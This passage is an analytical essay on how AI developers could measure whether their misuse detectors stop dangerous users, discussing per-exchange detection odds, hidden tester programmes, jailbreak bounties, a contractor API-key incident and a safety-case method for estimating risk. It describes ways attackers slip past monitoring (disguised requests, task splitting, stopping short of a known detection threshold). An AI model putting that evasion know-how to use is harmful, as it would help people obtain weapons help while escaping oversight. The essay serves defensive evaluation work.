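A detector that misses 95% of risky exchanges would therefore still stop 87% of the users. But this holds only if the project takes many exchanges. Anthropic assumes in its February 2026 risk report that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, though it admits that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session. If five exchanges were enough, the same detector would stop only 23% of users.

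Slow reviews also help attackers. If users complete ten more exchanges while a flag waits for a reviewer, only flags raised in the first 30 exchanges come in time, and the share of attackers who finish rises from 13% to 21%.

Differences between users matter more. Suppose half the users face a 10% chance of detection per exchange and the other half face none, perhaps because they disguise their requests better. The average chance is still 5%, but about 51% of users now finish undetected.

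| Chance of detection per exchange | Users who finish | When the typical caught user is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone | 13% | 12th exchange |
| 10% for half, none for the other half | 51% | 7th exchange |

A developer that studied only its banned accounts would think the second detector was better, because it catches people sooner. In fact it stops nobody in the more capable half. The same thing happens with any mixture of users. If $p$ is a user's chance of detection per exchange and $n$ the number of exchanges, then

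$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]\ \ge\ \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n,$$

so differences between users can only raise the share who finish above what the average suggests. A developer should therefore report how its most successful testers did as well as the average.

### Where the test cases come from

With simulated users, as in the benchmarks for the message buffer and for Magnet, the developer knows which users are dangerous, can record the exact exchange at which it would have stopped them, and can run thousands of cases. This is a good way to compare two detectors, but the simulated attackers do only what their designers thought of.

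Expert testers on unmarked accounts provide a more realistic test. A developer could hire biologists to spend two months on a harmless project that resembles a dangerous one, without telling its reviewers which accounts belong to the biologists. This would test the whole process, from linking conversations to the final decision. A few senior staff would have to know who the testers are, so that nobody reports one to the police. The main weakness is the small number of testers. If one attacker in 20 could avoid detection entirely, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten similar testers could.

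Anthropic's bug bounty tests whether participants can beat the classifiers, but not whether the company would notice a stranger who had beaten them, because Anthropic knows which accounts belong to participants. They register with a designated email address, use a special version of the model and try to get answers to eight set questions. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a subject).

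Software can now do some of this work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry on all 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months. A developer could use similar software to run many long projects on unmarked accounts. But an attacker who had it might get past the safeguards much faster than human testers do.

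Histories from known cases are useful because they come from real offenders. The developer can run a banned user's conversations through a new detector in order and see when it would have raised a flag. After studying its 832 banned cyber accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. Testing the classifiers on those same accounts would make them look more accurate than they are. It also wouldn't show how well they detect users Anthropic had missed, because it had already caught everyone in the set.

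Cases that outsiders discover are a better test of detection. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the Mythos access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Publishing only that response time would make a company look excellent, even though the flaw had gone unnoticed for weeks.

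With enough outside cases, a developer could estimate how many dangerous users its detector misses. Suppose police and other companies identify 20 dangerous users, and the detector had already flagged 12 of them, which suggests a recall of about 60%. If the detector has found 50 dangerous users in total, there are probably about 83 ($50/0.6$). Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a later catch. If people who evade the detector also tend to evade the police, this method overestimates recall and underestimates the number of dangerous users.

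A developer can find missed users directly by auditing a random sample of unflagged users, but the sample must be enormous. With the earlier figures of 10 dangerous users in a million and 75% recall, an audit of 10,000 unflagged users would find 0.025 missed users on average. If the audit found none, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it was missing fewer than about 300 users per million, which is 30 times the assumed number of dangerous users. Auditing users whose scores fall just below the threshold would find more of the missed users, but not those whose histories look entirely ordinary. The auditor may also fail to recognise a dangerous user, for the same reasons as any other reviewer.

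Anthropic ran something close to an audit after it discovered that its biological classifiers had not covered its contractors. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the 378 tests. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse but a handful of possibly dual-use conversations.

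This is reassuring about open requests for dangerous material, but much less so about task splitting, because the flags were for individual transcripts. The Next Web also mentions no human check of a sample that Sonnet 5 had passed, which would be needed to estimate how many it missed. Anthropic acknowledged that a dangerous person could probably have got a testing job, where harmful requests are part of the work. If a sample of 30 from 378 such transcripts is clean, the rest could still include about 34 bad ones, at 95% confidence.

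Appeals provide evidence about false alarms but none about misses. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 of 52,000 appealed bans, or 3.3%. The rate may have risen because the company made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more carefully. The published totals cover every kind of violation, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the overturned bans concerned biology.

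### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to turn test results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer, and several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It has four steps:

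1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to a catastrophe.
2. Testers try to get answers in any way and any order they like. Each tester's results form a curve that plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
3. The developer tests bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.
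4. The developer combines the curves into a distribution for $E(r)$, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

Next, the developer asks how many people would persist for that long. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that someone succeeds after spending time $t$ with an unguarded model, on which they make $Q$ requests per day. With safeguards, they reach the same chance of success later:

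$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

If there are $a$ attempts a year, each success causes damage $D$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected annual damage is

$$R_{\text{post}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer subtracts the damage it would expect if the model did not exist, and what remains is the risk that the model adds.

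Suppose, with invented figures, that someone needs 40 answers and would make two requests a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. Evading the classifiers adds two days per request, or 80 days in total. A 5% chance of a ban at each request means two bans on average, and if each ban adds ten days, the project takes 120 days. If 60 people in 100 would persist for 20 days but only 5 would persist for 120, the safeguards have stopped 55 of the 60.

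In this model a ban delays the attacker's project, whereas in the earlier calculation it ended the project. This is more realistic where people can easily open new accounts. The separate curves also show differences between testers that an average would hide. But the result depends heavily on how long attackers would persist. Testers can't measure this, so Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' judgement.

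They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The AI system affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests people make, or their order.
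- People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

Independence fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that many attackers can use at once. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, so a developer that always responds within one month would act before then. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. The method is also hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests. It covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it would exclude the working scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases.

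The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by saying that no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. But at Anthropic, an internal setting turned off both the blocking and the logging for contractors' traffic. The company rated the risk from its models as very low in February 2026, while this gap was still open, and corrected the rating to low in August.

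Anthropic's February report uses reasoning similar to Clymer and colleagues', arguing that an attacker who needs months of help gains little from a jailbreak that works only briefly. It repeats an earlier estimate that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and says Anthropic knew of none in more than six months. But the public version of its argument about known biological weapons includes no curves of testers' effort and no estimate of how long attackers would persist, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

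### What developers publish

Anthropic's account of offline monitoring shows how little an outsider can check. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 report why it had given the measure less priority, but did not give the number of conversations flagged, cases reviewed or actions taken. The monitoring might have found nothing, or more than the staff could handle, and these would call for opposite responses.

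The report also covers the possibility that an attacker gets substantial help by asking seemingly benign questions, which is the problem user-level detection is meant to solve. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to limit such tactics, but that is a statement of intent rather than a test result. The company also concedes that fixing privately discovered jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped, but doesn't say how long.

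Later system cards add little on this point. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. For automated AI research, it cites outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but that testing does not show whether Anthropic can detect dangerous users. OpenAI's published tests of safety context for GPT-6 Astra did not cover weapons of mass destruction. The case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse show that its investigators can find serious operations, but not what share of such operations they find.

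Outside evaluators have found weaknesses that developers missed. The blogger thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August risk report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's own programmes. This is good evidence that outside testing is worthwhile. But a jailbreak only shows that someone can get past a classifier, so the developer might still detect that person later from their history.

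The table below sets out what would make developers' main claims easier to check.

| Claim | What an outsider can check now | Figures that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers block dangerous requests | Some of it, by testing the model | Results for each group of testers, including the most successful |
| Offline monitoring was not worth prioritising | Only that the policy changed | Conversations flagged, cases reviewed and actions taken |
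| Few bans are mistaken | Total bans, appeals and reversals | The same totals for biology and cyber separately |
| Dangerous users are stopped in time | Almost nothing | Exchanges and days before detection, and the share of testers who finished |
| The safeguards cover all relevant traffic | Almost nothing | The share of traffic screened and logged on each product |

Some of these figures could help attackers. If a developer published that it needs about 30 exchanges to detect someone, a careful user would stop at 20. The developer could instead publish a broad range and give the exact figures to an auditor.

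METR had that kind of access when it reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on automated research. It saw redacted passages and questioned staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed. Readers may disagree with that criticism, but it is far more specific than anything they could have produced from the public version.

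Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the whole risk report but had not done so by August. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft using internal messages and code, and published the model's criticisms. This review may catch omissions, but it is not independent. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company.

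The same roadmap sets a January 2027 goal for building a system that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. Anthropic has not said publicly what share of test attacks the system must find, or how quickly. Embedded evaluators could set those targets before the system is finished and test it on accounts that its developers cannot identify.
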